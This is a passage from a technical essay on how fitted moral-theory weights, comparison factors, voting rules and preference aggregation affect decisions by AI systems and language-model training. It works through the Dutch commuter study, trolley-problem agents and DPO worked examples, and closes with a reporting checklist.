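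The published totals have another problem. Martinho and colleagues define a constant for each class as the utility of opposing a policy, but the totals add it to the utility of every policy. This makes no difference when the system compares two policies, but it would matter if the system had to decide whether to adopt a policy at all. For the largest class, the attributes of policy 16 have a utility of −0.785 and opposing it has a utility of 1.52, so the model predicts that only about 9% of the class would support it. The listed utility is the sum of the two, 0.735, which looks like mild approval.

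### Counting the comparison factor twice

A coefficient fit invites a different mistake. Suppose a designer reads the invented respondent's normalised weights, 0.23 and 0.77, as her credences. The designer then follows the philosophers' advice and puts the theories on a common scale, with one violation equal to 5 lives. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking the rule becomes

0.23 × n − 0.77 × 5

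which is zero at 16.7 lives. The respondent herself is indifferent at 3.3. Her coefficient per violation was 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.0, so it already contained the 5, and the designer has multiplied by it again. With ten lives at stake, the system would keep the rule, while she would break it 88% of the time.

To avoid this, the designer has to divide the rules theory's fitted weight by the comparison factor before multiplying that theory's values by the same factor. Dividing 1.0 by 5 gives 0.2, and normalising 0.3 and 0.2 gives her true credences, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying the rules theory's values by 5 then makes the system indifferent at 3.3 lives, as she is. Using 2 or 30 instead of 5 in both steps would also make it indifferent at 3.3 lives, but the credences would be wrong.

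This error is easy to miss because software for moral uncertainty often rescales theories automatically. The system in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the available options. Its designers gave utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics equal credence because roughly equal numbers of philosophers support each broad approach, so they did not count anything twice. But if someone entered 0.23 and 0.77 as credences in such a system, and the standard deviations were 1.41 lives and 0.5 violations, as in the earlier questionnaire, one violation would be worth 9.4 lives.

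### Shares with hand-picked values

Population shares don't include a factor for comparing value between theories, so designers who start from them have to get that factor from another source. Szabo and Modgil, who also treat credences as population shares, set aside the question of how to assign the theories' values.

Their example of a firefighting robot shows how much this leaves open. The robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Saving the insulin is worth 1 under utilitarianism, saving the patient is worth 3 under deontology, and all other values are 0. Because the robot forecasts badly, one of their methods lowers its credence in utilitarianism to 0.2 when it evaluates saving the insulin. Saving the insulin then scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and saving the patient scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

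The system would have saved the patient even without the adjustment, since the unadjusted scores are 0.6 and 1.2. Valuing the duty to the patient at 3 determines the decision, and the adjustment changes it only if that duty is worth between 0.5 and 1.5.

Szabo and Modgil also prove that adjusting credences separately for each action can lead a system to choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In their example, the insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under one form of utilitarianism, and 4 and 3 under another. The credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin but 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, so the weighted total is 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. They interpret this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total.

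The result may only reflect where the second theory's zero point was set. A theory's zero point is arbitrary, so subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's values should change nothing, but the insulin would then score 1.0 and the patient 0. When credences differ between actions, the result depends on the theories' zero points as well as their units.

### Using the fitted sum, rescaling it or varying it

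The simplest remedy is to use the fitted coefficients unchanged. The system scores breaking the rule at 0.3n − 1 and breaks it whenever the score is positive. This is enough if the system acts for one person in dilemmas like those in the questionnaire, because the decision then depends only on the product of credence and comparison factor.

The inverse temperature β is also harmless as long as the system simply picks the option with the higher score. It matters if the designer combines the score with anything else. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard result: the best policy chooses each response with a probability proportional to

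(original probability) × exp(reward / penalty strength)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to break or keep the rule, the penalty strength is 1, and the reward is the respondent's fitted sum. The trained model then breaks the rule to save ten people with probability 0.88, so it reproduces her slips as well as her values. If the designer had fitted the sum to answers she gave when tired, the probability would be 0.73.

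A decision rule that covers several people or classes cannot use their coefficients as fitted, because each person or class has its own noise level. The designer has to choose a common unit and state it, and the choice matters for policies 7 and 13. One option is variance normalisation. Another is to divide each class's utilities by its coefficient on something every class values, such as money.

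| Common unit | Lead of policy 7 over policy 13, in that unit |
|---|---|
| Each class's own noise, as published | 0.46 |
| Each class's standard deviation over the 16 policies | 0.17 |
| €300 of yearly tax | 0.90 |
| Five traffic deaths a year | −0.62 |

The last three figures would stay the same if the tax class answered more steadily, so each of these units solves the problem of noise, but they compare the classes differently. Measuring in tax gives the tax class little influence, because everything else matters little to it by comparison. Measuring in deaths makes its concern about tax look enormous, because its members hardly respond to deaths. Their coefficient on deaths is also imprecise (0.56, with a standard error of 0.30), so dividing by it gives an unreliable result. Money gives a more stable answer, but a euro may matter more to a poor commuter than to a rich one.

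A designer who can't defend any single unit can report how much each decision depends on the choice of unit. Policy 7 beats policy 13 unless the tax class's published utilities are multiplied by more than 1.7. As that multiplier varies from 0.5 to 2, only 8 of the 120 pairs of policies change order. Policy 1, which reduces everything, always comes first, and policy 12, which has longer journeys but lower tax and fewer injuries and deaths, always comes second. A government choosing among these policies could therefore leave the unit unsettled unless its best options were in one of those eight pairs.

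### Voting rules that need no comparison

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) look for rules that don't need a common unit. They start from *proportional say*, a version of the principle of equal say in which a theory's influence is proportional to its credence. They test two rules on agents that learn by trial and error in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the simplest world, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can divert it onto a track where it will hit one person.

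In *Nash voting*, a separate learning algorithm represents each theory. Each algorithm has the same budget of votes to cast for or against the available actions, and the agent weights the votes by credence. In a single dilemma, each algorithm casts all its votes for the action its theory ranks highest, so the agent follows the theory with more credence, however many people are on the track. An agent with the invented respondent's credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would break a rule to save one life.

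Nash voting also rules out compromise. In another version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism favours pushing the man, and deontology favours doing nothing. Diverting the trolley is neither theory's first choice but is fairly good on both, and Nash voting almost never selects it. The results improved somewhat when agents had to spread one voting budget over two dilemmas, because the algorithms then saved votes for a second dilemma that might matter more. But training often failed to reach a stable outcome.

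*Variance voting* instead uses variance normalisation. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, so an unusually serious dilemma counts for more than a trivial one. In their experiments, the agent's choices under this rule depended on the number of people at risk, and it chose the compromise when the credences were close.

An option that is bad under every theory can still change what an AI agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button to a trolley problem, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never pressed the button but became less willing to divert the trolley.

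A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the number of people at risk, X, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and each dilemma involves one decision. Diverting the trolley has a value of −1 on both theories, while doing nothing has a value of −X on utilitarianism and 0 on deontology. Without the button, the standard deviations are 2.67 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology, and an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 diverts the trolley to save five or more people. The button raises the standard deviations to 139.9 and 4.5. The agent would then divert the trolley only to save at least 22 people, so with at most 10 at risk it never does.

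Designers could delete an option that is worst on every theory, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would generalise to harder cases. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which implies that any deterministic voting rule that avoids all problems of this kind must either follow one theory regardless of the others or sometimes reject an option that is better on every theory.

Voting rules need credences but no comparison factor. However, a coefficient fit supplies credences only if the analyst already knows the comparison factor. If a designer entered 0.23 and 0.77 into Nash voting as credences, the rules theory would win every dilemma.

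Voting is better suited to mixture shares, which don't depend on the classes' units. In the Dutch study, the class that wants all four reductions has a majority, so it would win every single choice under Nash voting. A milder rule would choose the policy that more commuters are likely to prefer. In the fitted model, 64% of them favour policy 7 over policy 13, and the figure is still 64% if the tax class answers half as noisily. The drawback is that a large group with a weak preference can outvote a smaller group with a great deal at stake.

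Ecoffet and Lehman also mention asking human experts for a common scale, or inferring one from the actions the experts recommend under moral uncertainty. The inference works if the questions state how probable each theory is, as in Riedener's theorems. If the experts use their own credences, the designer again learns only the product of credence and comparison factor.

### Averages that anonymous answers cannot supply

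The audit of the Dutch study was possible because each commuter answered 16 questions. But datasets for training language models often pool answers from people whom the developer can't tell apart. Even if everyone's utilities are on one scale, pooled answers may not show which option has the higher average utility.

Suppose 60% of people favour breaking a certain rule, 40% favour keeping it, and everyone has β = 1. The table describes two populations that differ only in how strongly people feel.

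| Majority's preference for breaking | Minority's preference for keeping | Answers of "break it" | Average utility favours | Same answer when asked twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54.6% | Breaking, by 0.20 | 61% |
| 2.2 | 4.17 | 54.6% | Keeping, by 0.35 | 88% |

If each person gives one anonymous answer, the two populations produce the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn how the options rank by average reward without information about who gave which answer. This holds whenever there are at least two options and two types of people, and the probability of choosing an option varies continuously with its reward.

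They also prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way of combining people's rewards that produces the same ranking from every set of rewards consistent with the preference data. Multiplying the rewards can change the ranking because a product depends on the zero point of each person's scale. The result assumes that every type of person has the same choice curve. Fang and colleagues note that the usual model can identify rewards from comparisons only because it fixes the noise distribution in advance.

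With enough data, direct preference optimisation, a common method for training language models on comparisons, therefore ranks responses by their Borda count rather than their average value. Shirali and colleagues describe three possible replies to a question. Half of users value them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half at 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply has the highest average, 5. If all three replies appear equally often in the comparisons, training ranks the first reply above the second when users answer at a temperature of 1, but the second above the first at a temperature of 2, even though the users' values are the same.

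Less noise in people's choices can even lead to worse decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on how much average utility a developer can lose by seeing only comparisons. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person makes one comparison, with a larger β meaning less noise. When β is large, for every rule there is some population in which the best option has roughly β/2 times the average utility of the option the rule selects. People who always choose the option they prefer reveal only which one it is. Somewhat noisy choices also carry information about how much people prefer it, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference in utility is larger.

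Asking the same person twice would distinguish the two populations in the table. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with herself, and that the gap between those two rates equals half of the lasting disagreement in the population, measured as a variance. An option to abstain shows whether some people have no preference and choose only because they must, which repeats do not show. In simulations, only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably showed whether a system should treat disagreement as noise, adapt to each user or ask for more information.

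Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to approximately correct standard training. They also give a method that learns the average exactly if every type of person answers every question. This method uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree, and they prove that any exact method of this direct kind must do the same when there are more than three types. In reward models trained on simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text, it raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

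Their more practical suggestion is to fit a reward model for each type and average the results. For moral judgments, this has the same problem as the Dutch study, because each type's rewards would be in units of its own response noise.

Response times make it possible to learn the average without identifying anyone. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) models a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the preferred option and ends when it reaches a boundary on either side. A stronger preference makes the drift faster, so the person answers sooner. In the table's second population, answers would take about a third less time on average than in the first.

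Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the average preference, even if each person answers only once. On simulated data and a real dataset of choices between money now and money later, their method did as well as one that was given the boundary in advance, while a method that used choices alone remained biased however much data it used.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary, which the paper describes as "tantamount to assuming a common temperature". A cautious person with a distant boundary takes longer to answer, and the method would treat the delay as a sign of a weaker preference. This seems a serious limitation for moral dilemmas, where people may answer slowly because they think the decision is important.

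### What to report with fitted weights

Anyone who publishes weights of this kind for others to use should state the following.

- The full formula, so that readers can see whether each weight is a coefficient weight, a mixture share or a posterior model probability.
- How the analyst coded each theory's values: the unit, the range, and the questions over which any standard deviation was taken.
- The raw coefficients with their standard errors. Normalised weights alone do not let a reader change the units.
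- Where the model fixes the noise, and whether the noise can differ between people, classes or kinds of question. If it can, the coefficients for every group.
- Any comparison factor, with the reason for choosing it. The report should also say whether the weights already include it.
- For weights called credences, the evidence that respondents combine theories in the way the formula assumes.
- How many questions each person answered, whether any were repeats, and whether people could say that they were undecided.
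- The decision rule in which the weights belong, and which decisions would change over the plausible range of comparison factors.
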